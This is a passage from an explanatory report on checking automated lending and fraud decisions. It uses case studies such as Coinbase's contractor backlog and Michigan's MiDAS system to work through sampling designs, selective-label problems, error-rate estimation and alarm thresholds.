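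Coinbase then hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" the backlog, in the words of the order quoted by JD Supra. Three of them cleared about 73,000 alerts, an average of about 24,000 each, though each contractor may have been a firm with many staff. At ten minutes an alert, 73,000 alerts would take one person about 81 months. The contractors also had little to compare the alerts with, because Coinbase's files on retail customers had historically contained little more than a copy of a photo ID.

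Coinbase did not check whether contractors attended their training and had no system for auditing the quality of their work, according to McDermott Will & Emery. Coinbase eventually hired an outside firm to check the 73,000 cleared alerts. More than half failed, and one contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled. The audit firm reported this in July 2022. Schulte Roth & Zabel (2023) note that the regulator first heard of the problem that month, although Coinbase had agreed in February to report such issues as they arose.

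The failure rate measures how often contractors failed to follow proper procedure, so it does not mean that half the alerts involved criminals. The contractors appeared to be doing what the regulator wanted, since the backlog was shrinking. Only a second review of a sample of their work showed that Coinbase would have to redo much of it.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rare comparison between decisions with and without human involvement. In October 2013 it introduced a system called MiDAS that looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers reported. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals ruling, gives the claimants' account of how the system worked. It sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. It also spread a person's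 earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who worked for one month and then lost the job could appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. People found guilty of fraud had to repay the money and could owe a penalty of four times the amount.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants and their lawyers challenged the system in court. It later reviewed its past findings and determined that 85% of 40,195 made by the system alone were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 in which staff had some involvement.

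The comparison does not establish that staff halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. The cases they handled may have been stronger from the start, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a brief look. The 44% is more informative by itself, since it means that about 9,900 people were wrongly accused of fraud even though an employee had taken part in the decision. Staff worked within the same process as the computer, with the same flags and unanswered questionnaires, and a person who never read the questionnaire could not explain the discrepancy to either.

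### Signs that were visible beforehand

At GMAC and Cigna, the workload figures were the simplest sign that no one was reading the files. Anyone there could have divided working hours by the number of signatures. The lender can do the same calculation from its log. If one reviewer closed 3,000 files in 150 hours, each file got at most three minutes on average instead of the intended fifteen. The lender can then tell that the review is not being done as designed, without knowing how diligent the reviewer is.

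Another sign was how little information reviewers could open, which was evident before anyone handled a case. Cigna's process gave its doctors no patient records, and Coinbase's customer files were nearly empty. A manager can test for this by taking one known error and checking whether the reviewer's screen shows the information needed to recognise it. The lender's team would need the payslip to find a doubled income, because the income field alone would not reveal the error.

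How managers described and rewarded the work was also a warning sign. Cigna's scorecards counted cases handled, and "burn through" is an instruction to work fast. At Coinbase, contractors could have reduced the number of open alerts fastest by closing them all unread. At Michigan's agency, accusations of fraud rose sharply after MiDAS began. That sudden rise was a reason to investigate a few dozen cases from scratch before sending out thousands more, even though the software could have been finding fraud that staff had missed.

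Finally, the organisations learned little from the people affected. Cigna forecast that 5% would appeal, but a low number of appeals is almost no evidence of how many denials are correct. Michigan treated silence as an admission. In three of the four cases, outsiders exposed the failure: a patient, a homeowner's lawyer and claimants. Coinbase's own auditors found its contractors' errors, but only after a regulator had begun supervising the company.

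These signs are easier to see in hindsight, and some firms with heavy workloads and speed targets presumably never have a scandal. Four failures cannot show how often each sign leads to a scandal. Only the workload calculation does not depend on prediction, because a reviewer who had no time to read the file did not review it.

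## Choosing which decisions to review

Even if the lender's reviewers have the time and documents that the signers at GMAC and Cigna lacked, the lender must choose which 2,000 of its 100,000 monthly decisions they read. Files that look risky contain the most mistakes to correct, but estimating the overall error rate also requires reviewing files that look safe.

### Samples drawn by chance

A *random sample* is a set of cases drawn by chance with known probabilities, regardless of the score the system gave them. In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of being chosen, here 2%. As in the earlier example, the 2,000 files contain about 20 errors, including 8 in which a parent was wrongly refused. That is enough to reveal a common fault that nobody suspected, but a rare one may not appear at all.

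The Australian auditing standard, AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling*, describes an easy way to draw the files. The auditor picks a random starting point among the first 50 items and takes every 50th item from there, which would give the lender 2,000 files. This works unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. If a partner website sends applications in batches of 50, each sorted by loan size, every sampled file from that site will have the same rank in its batch. The standard also advises against taking a block of consecutive items, such as all the files from one Tuesday, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

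A *stratified sample* divides the decisions into groups, called strata, with each decision in exactly one group, and draws a separate random sample from each. The lender might separate refusals from approvals, or broker applications from online ones, so that it can decide how many files to read from each group instead of leaving it to chance. Under the Australian standard, auditors can project the results from a stratum only onto that stratum. They then combine the projections. For example, 20% of the items in an account may hold 90% of its value. A sample of those items supports a conclusion about that 90%, but the auditor needs other evidence about the rest, unless it is too small to matter.

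Auditors often care more about the amount of money in error than about the number of errors. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they draw individual dollars at random and examine the item each dollar belongs to. *Monetary unit sampling*, HighBond's guide to audit software, explains that a $1,000 item is therefore four times as likely to be selected as a $250 item. Suppose applicants ask the lender for $1 billion in a month and the lender draws 2,000 of those dollars, so that each represents $500,000. A $10,000 application then has a 2% chance of selection, and a $100,000 application has a 20% chance. If reviewers find that a sampled $10,000 loan should have been $5,000, half of it was wrong, so the lender adds half of $500,000, or $250,000, to its estimate of the money wrongly lent.

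HighBond warns that this method can miss problems in small transactions. If the wrongly refused parents asked for $5,000 on average, the sample would contain about four of them instead of eight. An insurer that weights claims by the amount it paid makes a worse mistake, because a claim it refused in full has a value of zero and can never enter the sample. Weighting by the amount claimed avoids this.

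### Cases that look risky

A *targeted sample* contains cases marked as risky by a score, a rule or the value of the case. Selecting low-confidence scores leads reviewers to many errors, but misses errors in high-confidence decisions. A rule can look for a specific fault, but someone must first suspect it. Reviewers who read every refusal of an applicant on parental allowance would find the lender's faulty rule within a day, but only if someone had thought to check those refusals. Complaints reveal wrongful refusals far more often than wrongful approvals, because customers complain about faults they notice and mind. AI-generated risk flags can also be used to select cases, but they miss risks that the AI does not recognise.

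*Sampling Methodologies* (2020), an examiners' handbook from the OCC, which supervises US national banks, lets examiners use targeted samples to find problems. It suggests concentrating on areas that have grown, changed, drawn customer complaints or been criticised in earlier examinations. But it forbids examiners to estimate an error rate from such a sample.

In one of the handbook's invented examples, a bank is still recording interest as income on 100 overdue or weak commercial loans, and examiners check whether it should have stopped. They read 24 of the loans, including all four of the riskiest, and find five mistakes, a rate of 21%. Four of the mistakes are in the four riskiest loans. The fifth is in one of ten loans they read from a category of 50. If they had chosen those ten at random, they could estimate five mistakes in that category and nine among all 100 loans. But they chose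 the loans by judgement, so they may report only that they read 24 and found five mistakes.

### Learning to defer

A lender that sends people the cases where its model is least confident assumes that people will do better on them. The car-loan experiment described earlier casts doubt on this, because human underwriters did worst on complex loans. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate how likely the model and a reviewer each are to be right on a given case, then send people the cases where they would help most.

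Suppose a reviewer has time for one more file. On file A, the model has a 70% chance of being right and the reviewer 72%. On file B, the chances are 80% and 95%. A lender that looks only at the model's confidence sends the reviewer file A, which raises the chance of a correct decision by two percentage points. With learning to defer, the lender would gain fifteen points by sending file B instead, because the method also takes the reviewer's accuracy into account.

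Early methods ignored the limits on people's time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that these methods would send every case to one fraud analyst if that analyst was better than everyone else. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by using one model to predict fraud, another to predict each analyst's mistakes, and an optimiser to assign a whole batch of cases without exceeding anyone's capacity. Training gives more weight to costlier mistakes. In tests on applications to open bank accounts, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

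The nine analysts in those tests were simulated, as were the 50 in *FiFAR*, a dataset that Alves (2023) built because no public data on real fraud analysts existed for this purpose. The 8.4% is therefore weak evidence about a real team, whose accuracy may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of disease-free cases they judged correctly, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's own method tracks whether the reviewer's recent answers were right, but only for cases that the system sent to the reviewer and someone later verified.

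Learning to defer may be a good way to use scarce reviewers, but the cases it selects are not enough on their own to estimate the error rate across all decisions. Suppose the lender uses it to choose all 2,000 files and reviewers find 140 errors. The other 98,000 decisions might contain 100 errors or 5,000. The reviewed files do not represent those decisions, because they had no chance of being selected.

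The same gap can cause errors in the routing system. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns from experts how far to trust answers at each confidence level. The system gets no feedback on answers it accepts without review. If the first few answers reviewed at some level happen to be correct, it may stop sending cases from that level and never get the evidence that would change its estimate. The paper's algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate until enough reviews have come in. However, the model assumes that accuracy at each level stays constant, so a lender whose applicants change needs to keep sampling confident decisions indefinitely.

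### A mixed sample of 2,000

The lender can combine targeted and random review. It puts 5,000 low-confidence decisions in one stratum, 5,000 high-value decisions in another, and the remaining 90,000 in a third. A decision that is both low-confidence and high-value goes in the low-confidence stratum. The lender then reviews a random sample from each stratum, taking a much larger share from the two riskier strata. The results below are invented and assume that reviewers recognise every error.

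| Stratum | Decisions | Files reviewed | Errors found | Error rate | Decisions per file reviewed | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 5,000 | 800 | 56 | 7.0% | 6.25 | 350 |
| High value | 5,000 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 12.5 | 100 |
| All others | 90,000 | 800 | 5 | 0.6% | 112.5 | 563 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 69 | 1.0% (weighted) | | about 1,010 |

Each error found counts as many times as there are decisions per reviewed file in its stratum. In general,

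estimated errors = sum of 1/π over the errors found

where π is the probability with which the lender selected that file. The result is about 1,010 errors, or 1.0% of decisions. A manager who simply divided 69 errors by 2,000 files would report 3.5%, more than three times too high.

The five errors among the other decisions account for 56% of the estimate. Finding a sixth would have raised the estimate by about 112, while finding another low-confidence error would have raised it by only about 6. Those five errors also account for about 96% of the estimate's variance, the usual measure of how much an estimate would change between random draws. The square root of the variance, here about 255 errors, is the *standard error*, which is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance.

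How the lender divides its 2,000 reviews affects both how many errors it finds and how precisely it can estimate the total:

| Design | Low confidence | High value | All others | Errors found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 100 | 100 | 1,800 | 20 | 220 |
| Mixed | 800 | 400 | 800 | 69 | 255 |
| Most precise | 281 | 154 | 1,565 | 33 | 200 |

The mixed design finds more than three times as many errors as a simple random sample but gives a slightly less precise estimate of the total. The most precise design is Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's share of the reviews proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its error rate. The lender does not know these rates in advance, but it can use last month's estimates.

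The mixed design is a reasonable compromise if the lender wants to correct many mistakes and can accept a rougher estimate. However, a manager who sees only five errors in 800 ordinary files might move those reviews to the low-confidence stratum. The lender would then find about 51 more errors a month but lose its only evidence on the ordinary files, which make up 90% of its decisions.

Real reviewers will also miss some errors, and they tend to miss a larger share where errors are rare. If they missed two of the five errors in the ordinary files, the estimate would fall from about 1,010 to about 790.

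### Small groups of customers

A simple random sample provides little information about small groups. If 1,000 of the lender's 100,000 applicants are self-employed farmers, the sample will contain about 20 of them. If the software decides 5% of their applications wrongly, five times the average rate, those 20 files will contain one error on average. About 36% of monthly samples will contain none, and even two errors in a month would look like chance.

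The lender can treat the farmers as a separate stratum and read 300 of their files, which would contain about 15 errors. When it estimates the overall error rate, it weights each of these files by 1,000/300, or about 3.3. Those 300 reviews leave fewer for everyone else, so the lender cannot do this for every small group each month. It could rotate the groups or combine several months of results, though a year of simple random samples would include only about 240 farmers. For a group of 50 applicants, it can read every file.

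Creating a stratum is harder when the lender does not know who belongs to the group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audits a US lending platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. The law prohibits such lenders from collecting applicants' protected characteristics, such as race, so the platform used surname and location to estimate the probability that each person belonged to a racial group, and first names to estimate gender.

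Such estimates can hide part of a problem. Suppose a lender assigns 1,000 people to a group, but only 700 of them belong to it. If the error rate is 5% for those 700 and 1% for the other 300, even a perfect review of all 1,000 files would find an error rate of 3.8%. The lender would also miss members it had assigned to other groups.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Reviewing files can show whether the software follows the lender's policy, for example when it has refused a parent against that policy. It can't show whether the refusal cut-off of 40 is a good one, because no file shows whether someone the policy excludes would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the *selective labels problem*, in which a firm observes outcomes only for the cases that its past decisions selected. A payment firm has the same difficulty,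 since it can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through.

A lender's approved loans are a poor guide to how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the customers it approved in the normal way. Monedo normally accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the randomly approved applicants it would have accepted anyway fell that far behind at the usual 39% rate, then roughly 73% to 84% of the others did. By that estimate, most of Monedo's refusals were sound, but roughly a sixth to a quarter of the people it normally refused would have repaid.

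In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues tested a scoring model on past customers and found that only 1.4% of those it accepted were bad borrowers. The figure rose to 21% when they applied the model to the full range of applicants.

Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, a practice called *reject inference*. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine such methods on the randomly approved loans, and without those loans they could not have known which methods helped. Five did worse overall than ignoring refused applicants, and the worst was to assume that every refused applicant would have defaulted. The best method, which the researchers developed, reduced the share of bad loans among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%.

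Mansouri (2026) proves in *Hidden Tails* that even unlimited records of observed outcomes can leave a wide range of possible risks. An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how far hidden outcomes differ from observed ones, but this method requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval, which a strict cut-off does not allow. The range also narrows if the firm recovers some of the hidden outcomes. In tests on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the results and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the most informative ones removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random selection.

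Some hidden outcomes are easy to find out. A bank can ask a cardholder whether a blocked payment was genuine. A lender can check credit-bureau records to see whether people it refused repaid loans elsewhere, but this leaves out everyone who could not get another loan.

### Letting a small share through

The most direct remedy is to let a small random share of refused cases through and see what happens. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat uses invented numbers to explain how the payment company Stripe does this. Its software scores a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. Stripe lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 blocks would have been right. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below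 50 and go through. The software would catch about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

Letting through the same 5% of payments at every score wastes money, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends lowering the probability of release as the score rises. In his example the probability is 30% at a score of 55 and 20% at 65, and it might be one in a thousand or less near 100. For each payment the firm records the score, what the software would normally have done, what it actually did, and the probability, which is needed later to calculate the payment's weight. A fraud with a one-in-a-thousand chance of release gets a weight of 1,000, so a few such cases can dominate the estimate, as the five ordinary errors did in the mixed sample.

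The firm also needs a loss limit. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately allows $10,000 of fraud losses a month. For a lender the cost can be much higher. A lender that refuses 40,000 applicants a month might approve 200 of them at random for $5,000 each. If 40% default and the lender loses $3,000 on each default, the experiment costs $240,000 a month. Capping these loans at $1,000 would cut the cost to $48,000 if the default rate and the share of each loan lost stayed the same, but the lender would learn less about how people repay larger loans. Since defaults take months to appear, the monthly limit has to apply to the amount lent rather than to losses so far.

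In theory, it can be best to continue such approvals indefinitely. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) analyses a simplified setting in which the decision-maker cannot tell applicants apart. In that setting, the policy with the best average result over an unlimited future always keeps some chance of acceptance, however bad the results so far. A real lender has a shorter horizon and can run out of money, so this result supports small, repeated experiments more than large ones. Repeating them is also useful because a lending policy can change how later applicants behave, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes.

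### Legal and ethical objections

The law may prevent a lender from approving applicants at random. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. British rules require lenders to take proper account of whether the borrower can afford the loan, and US law requires mortgage lenders to assess the borrower's ability to repay. The experiment may therefore have to cover only applicants who pass these tests but were refused for other reasons, such as too small an expected profit. Applicants who fail the tests have no chance of approval, so the lender cannot learn whether they would have repaid, and weighting cannot fix this.

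Anti-discrimination law also distinguishes between reviewing a file and granting a loan. A US lender can review extra files from a small racial group, but raising that group's chance of a random approval would treat applicants differently because of race.

Banks cannot let through a random share of payments to people under sanctions. But their analysts can investigate a random sample of the money-laundering alerts that software closed, which doesn't let through any payment the bank would otherwise have stopped.

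The ethical objection is that the experiment can harm the people in it. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, although Monedo would have approved some of them anyway. A borrower who defaults may end up with more debt and a damaged credit record. Manapat explains that the merchant usually bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a purchase. A processor that deliberately releases suspicious payments should therefore reimburse its merchants.

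Approving some applicants at random also means that applicants who look identical get different decisions. But those who are refused are no worse off than they would have been without the experiment, and a lender that never tests its cut-off may wrongly turn away creditworthy people for years. The argument for random approval is strong for card payments, because the firm can repay the losses in full. It is weaker for loans, where it justifies small loans to applicants just below the cut-off who can afford the repayments, particularly if the lender agrees to write off the debts of those who default.

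### Keeping the selection honest

Even a well-designed sample fails if reviewers or the people under review can influence which files enter it. Reviewers who choose their own cases will tend to take short, complete files. Under the Australian standard, even auditors who select items informally should not avoid those that are hard to locate. Suppose 5,000 of the lender's files lack a payslip and 10% of those decisions are wrong. Those files contain half of the lender's 1,000 errors, so reviewers who skip them will estimate an error rate of about 0.5% instead of 1%. If a document is missing, the reviewer should look for other evidence and record the gap. Replacing a file is reasonable only if there was no real decision to review, for example because the entry was a duplicate.

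Staff in the business line can distort the sample if they can predict which decisions reviewers will choose. Lending staff who know that reviewers read every loan above $50,000 can split a $60,000 loan into two of $30,000, and those who know that reviewers take files from the first Monday of the month can be more careful that day. The lender should have someone outside the lending department draw the sample by computer after the decisions are final. If the lender keeps the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its choices, an auditor can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced a selected file.

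| Choice | Useful for | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Estimating the overall error rate and finding unsuspected faults | Letting reviewers choose or swap files |
| Stratified sample | Comparing groups and getting enough files from small ones | Pooling the results without weights |
| Value-weighted sample | Estimating how much money is in error | Weighting by the amount paid, which excludes refusals |
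| Low-confidence cases | Correcting many errors per hour of review | Reporting their error rate as the system's |
| Cases chosen by rule | Checking a suspected fault | Using a rule that the business line can predict |
| Cases chosen from complaints | Finding faults that customers notice | Taking few complaints as proof of few errors |
| Learning to defer | Sending people the cases where they help most | Dropping the random sample |
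| Random release of refused cases | Learning whether refusals and blocks were justified | Failing to record each case's probability or to limit losses |

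## Setting the sample size and the alarm threshold

The lender reviews 2,000 files a month because that is as many as three or four employees can read. Whether that is enough depends on what the lender wants to learn. A sample large enough to show that errors are rare may still be too small to show within a month that the error rate has doubled.

### When reviewers find no errors

Suppose reviewers read *n* random files and find nothing wrong. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a sample can miss errors by chance. The probability that all *n* files are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is therefore the solution of

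(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This 95% upper limit on the error rate is called the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no errors.

If reviewers find no errors in 2,000 files, the limit is 0.15%. It would be almost the same if the lender made a million decisions a month, because the number of files read matters far more than the share. But the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only a share *d*, the limit becomes 3/(*d* × *n*), or 0.25% at the lender's assumed detection rate of 60%. A team that approves every file unread will also report no errors, but its *d* is zero, so no limit can be calculated from its reports. A month with no reported errors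 would be suspicious at this lender, because the probability of one is about six in a million with an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of 60%.

The lender can also use the formula to choose a sample size. To support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of decisions are wrong, it needs to review 5,000 files without finding an error, which would take two and a half months.

The limits are much weaker for small groups. A simple random sample contains about 20 of the lender's 1,000 self-employed farmers. If all 20 files are clean, the exact upper limit is 14%, or 23% after allowing for missed errors. The software could be wrongly deciding one in ten farmers' applications, and 20 clean files would still be unsurprising. Reading 300 farmers' files and finding no errors would lower the limit to about 1.7%.

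### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

When reviewers do find errors, the lender can estimate the true rate by dividing by the detection rate:

estimated error rate = errors found ÷ (files reviewed × detection rate)

Twelve errors in 2,000 files, with 60% detection, imply a rate of 1%.

The formula assumes that all twelve are real. Reviewers who wrongly challenge 1% of sound decisions will object to about 32 files in total, or 1.59%. The lender could allow for this by calculating

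estimated error rate = (share challenged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

which again gives 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the lender believed that rate to be 1.3% instead of 1%, its estimate would fall to about 0.5%. It is safer to have a second person confirm each challenge, which means rereading only 32 files.

Chance affects the estimate too. The number of rare errors in a random sample approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each count when the average is known. Finding twelve errors is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average from 6.2 to 21. If the detection rate is exactly 60%, the true error rate is therefore between about 0.5% and 1.75%.

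The lender will not know the detection rate exactly. Suppose it tested reviewers on 40 known errors and they caught 24. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. Combining the extremes of that range with the extremes for the number of errors found widens the interval for the error rate to between 0.4% and 2.3%. This is somewhat too cautious, because both figures are unlikely to be at their extremes together. About five-sixths of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from having found only twelve errors. Over a year with 144 errors found, most of it would come from the 40-case test instead. More testing of reviewers would therefore do most to improve the annual figure, while checking more files would do most to improve the monthly one.

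### An alarm for a doubled error rate

Before seeing the month's results, someone must also set the *alarm threshold*, which is the number of errors found in a sample at which the firm must act on the system. Without a threshold set in advance, a manager can explain away any number of errors.

At the normal error rate of 1%, reviewers find an average of 12 errors a month. If the rate doubles to 2%, they find an average of 24. With a threshold of 20, the lender raises a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and notices the doubling in about 82% of bad ones. Other thresholds exchange one kind of mistake for the other:

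| Files reviewed a month | Alarm at | False alarm in a normal month | Doubling noticed in a given month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 errors | 16% | 97% |
| 2,000 | 20 errors | 2% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 24 errors | 0.1% | 53% |
| 200 | 2 errors | 34% | 69% |
| 200 | 4 errors | 3% | 22% |
| 200 | 5 errors | 0.8% | 10% |

A sample of 200 files is too small for the alarm to work, because reviewers find an average of 1.2 errors in a normal month and 2.4 in a bad one, which are too close to tell apart. An alarm set at two errors would go off in a third of normal months, so staff would soon learn to ignore it. An alarm set at four would fail to go off in nearly four in five bad months. The lender could wait until it had 2,000 files, but that would take ten months, during which the software would make about 10,000 more wrong decisions than usual.

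Even with the larger sample, the lender will often miss smaller changes. If the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the monthly alarm at 20 errors goes off only 35% of the time. Over three months, reviewers would find an average of 54 errors instead of 36, and a quarterly alarm at 49 would go off about 77% of the time, again with false alarms in about 2% of normal quarters. The lender can run both alarms, a monthly one for sudden faults and a quarterly one for slow deterioration, although using both will produce more false alarms.

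The 2% false alarm rate is optimistic because it assumes that every normal month has an error rate of exactly 1%. If the error rate rises to 1.2% in a month, which the lender might not consider a problem, the alarm has a 9% chance of going off. Even at exactly 1%, the lender has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A more serious weakness is that the count depends on the reviewers as well as the software. If the error rate doubles while the detection rate falls from 60% to 30%, reviewers will still find about 12 errors and no alarm will sound. The lender should therefore also treat an unusually low count as a warning. Reviewers find five or fewer errors in only about 2% of normal months, so a count that low is a reason to check the reviewers' work before concluding that the software has improved.

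### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers have used rules of this kind since the 1920s. In *acceptance sampling*, a buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery and rejects the delivery if the number of defective items exceeds a limit. The buyer chooses the sample size and the limit together to keep two risks tolerable, the seller's risk of having a good delivery rejected and the buyer's own risk of accepting a bad one. The lender's alarm works the same way. It uses a sample of 2,000 files and a limit of 19 errors, which gives a 2% risk of an alarm in a normal month and an 18% risk of no alarm in a month when errors have doubled.

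Many plans save work by inspecting in two stages. US bank examiners do this when they check the mortgage application data that lenders must report. Under guidelines from the FFIEC, the council through which US financial regulators coordinate examinations, examiners first review only part of the sample. They can stop if the errors in every data field they check are below a threshold, but otherwise they may have to review the rest. Dodd Frank Update, a trade publication, reports that a lender whose errors exceed the thresholds must correct its data and possibly resubmit it.

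A buyer who rejects a factory's delivery can send it back or inspect every item in it. A lender that rejects a month of decisions can do neither, because the decisions have already taken effect and rereading them all would cost too much. Accepting a month is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, since nineteen errors found in the sample would not trigger the alarm but would imply an error rate of about 1.6%.

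### Looking at the results early

The thresholds above apply to a complete month. Suppose reviewers read 100 files on each of 20 working days, and every evening a manager tests whether the errors so far are significantly above normal. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm during the month is roughly 25%, which is lower than for 20 independent tests because these tests reuse the same files. If the manager kept testing indefinitely, a false alarm would eventually be certain. It is just as harmful for a manager who dislikes the result to keep asking for another hundred files until the figures look better, then stop.

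One remedy is to decide beforehand how many times to look at the results and use a stricter threshold at every look. A more flexible remedy is a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval after each file, with a 95% probability that *all* the intervals contain the true value. The reviewer can then look at the results after every file and stop at any time.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, apply this idea to company accounts. An auditor wants to know what fraction of the total recorded value is wrong. Let *w* be a transaction's share of the total value and *f* the fraction of its own value that is misstated. The target, *m*, is the sum of *w* × *f* over all transactions. The auditor chooses a width, say five percentage points, and a tolerated risk of error, say 5%, and then works as follows:

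1. Draw one unaudited transaction at random, with a probability *q* proportional to its value.
2. Audit it and record *f*.
3. For every possible value of *m* from 0 to 100%, update an imaginary bet against that value. Each bet starts with $1.
4. Rule out every value whose bet has grown to $20.
5. Rule out values that are now impossible. The total misstatement can't be less than what the auditor has already found, or more than that plus everything still unaudited.
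6. Stop if the remaining values span no more than the chosen width. Otherwise draw again.

After each audit, the money in a bet changes according to

new amount = old amount × [1 + λ(*Z* − μ)]

where *Z* is *f* × *w*/*q*, μ is the misstatement that should still be left if the value under test is right, and λ is the size and direction of the bet, which the auditor must fix before the draw. Dividing by *q* corrects for the fact that large transactions are more likely to be drawn. For the true value of *m*, *Z* equals μ on average, so the bet is fair. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts at $1 and can never fall below zero has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching $20. The auditor therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the truth, however often they look.

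For example, suppose an auditor is testing whether 20% of the money is misstated and bets as boldly as possible that the figure is lower. If each transaction is a tiny part of the total, every clean one multiplies the bet's value by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After 14 clean transactions the bet is worth about $22.70, and the auditor rules out 20%. The exact version of the rule of three gives the same answer, because 0.8¹⁴ is just under 5%. But one completely wrong transaction would permanently reduce the bet to zero. Shekhar and colleagues use more cautious bets that adjust to the results so far.

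The method can also use AI-generated scores that predict *f*. If auditors know that the scores are accurate to within a certain margin, they can draw transactions in proportion to value times score, which concentrates the work where the misstatement probably is. They usually don't know this for a new set of accounts, so they draw by value alone and use the scores only to reduce sampling error. If the transactions drawn have higher scores than expected, the sample probably contains more than its share of errors, and the method adjusts for that. The size of the adjustment depends on how well earlier scores matched the audit results, so useless scores have almost no effect. The 95% guarantee holds however accurate the scores are.

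In simulations, drawing transactions by value gave narrower intervals than giving each one the same chance, especially when a few large transactions held most of the money. With equal chances and without step 5, auditors had to check every transaction to narrow the interval to five points. Scores that closely tracked the true errors further reduced the number of checks. But the accounts were invented, some had only 200 transactions, and the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped fund the research.

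An interval five points wide would be useless to a lender whose error rate is about 1%, and a much narrower one requires checking many more files. The method also assumes that the auditor's findings are correct. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, the interval will reliably contain the amount of error those reviewers would have found in the whole set, and the lender still has to adjust it for the errors they miss. The bets can be updated once a day for a whole batch of files, so reviewers need not work one file at a time.

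The approach comes from elections, where officials check random ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) notes that errors in votes and accounts are usually zero or small but occasionally large. This makes simple approximations, such as assuming a bell curve, very inaccurate. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, and *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) extends it to audit results that arrive late. The second extension would suit a lender that has to wait for an applicant's documents.

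Other recent work lets the auditor adjust the sampling as results come in. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), the auditor resets the chance of drawing from each group before every audit, using only earlier results, and weights each finding accordingly. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) compares its adaptive method with several others, one of which has people label 100 items first, then draws partly according to the model's uncertainty and partly at random. As in the lender's mixed sample, the random part keeps some reviews on cases the model rates as safe.

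### Quality control in US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States decide who qualifies and for how much, and a national system of sample reviews measures how often they get the amount wrong. In fiscal year 2023, reviewers checked 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, or about one household in 490 (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*).

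The federal regulations in eCFR's *Sampling* set each state's sample size. A state with at least 60,000 cases a month must review 2,400 a year, or only 1,020 if it promises not to blame the sample size for the resulting error rate. The smallest states review 300. Reviewers can't replace a selected case with an easier one. They re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information, as Chohlas-Wood describes. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has estimated that one review takes about nine hours, 36 times as long as the lender allows.

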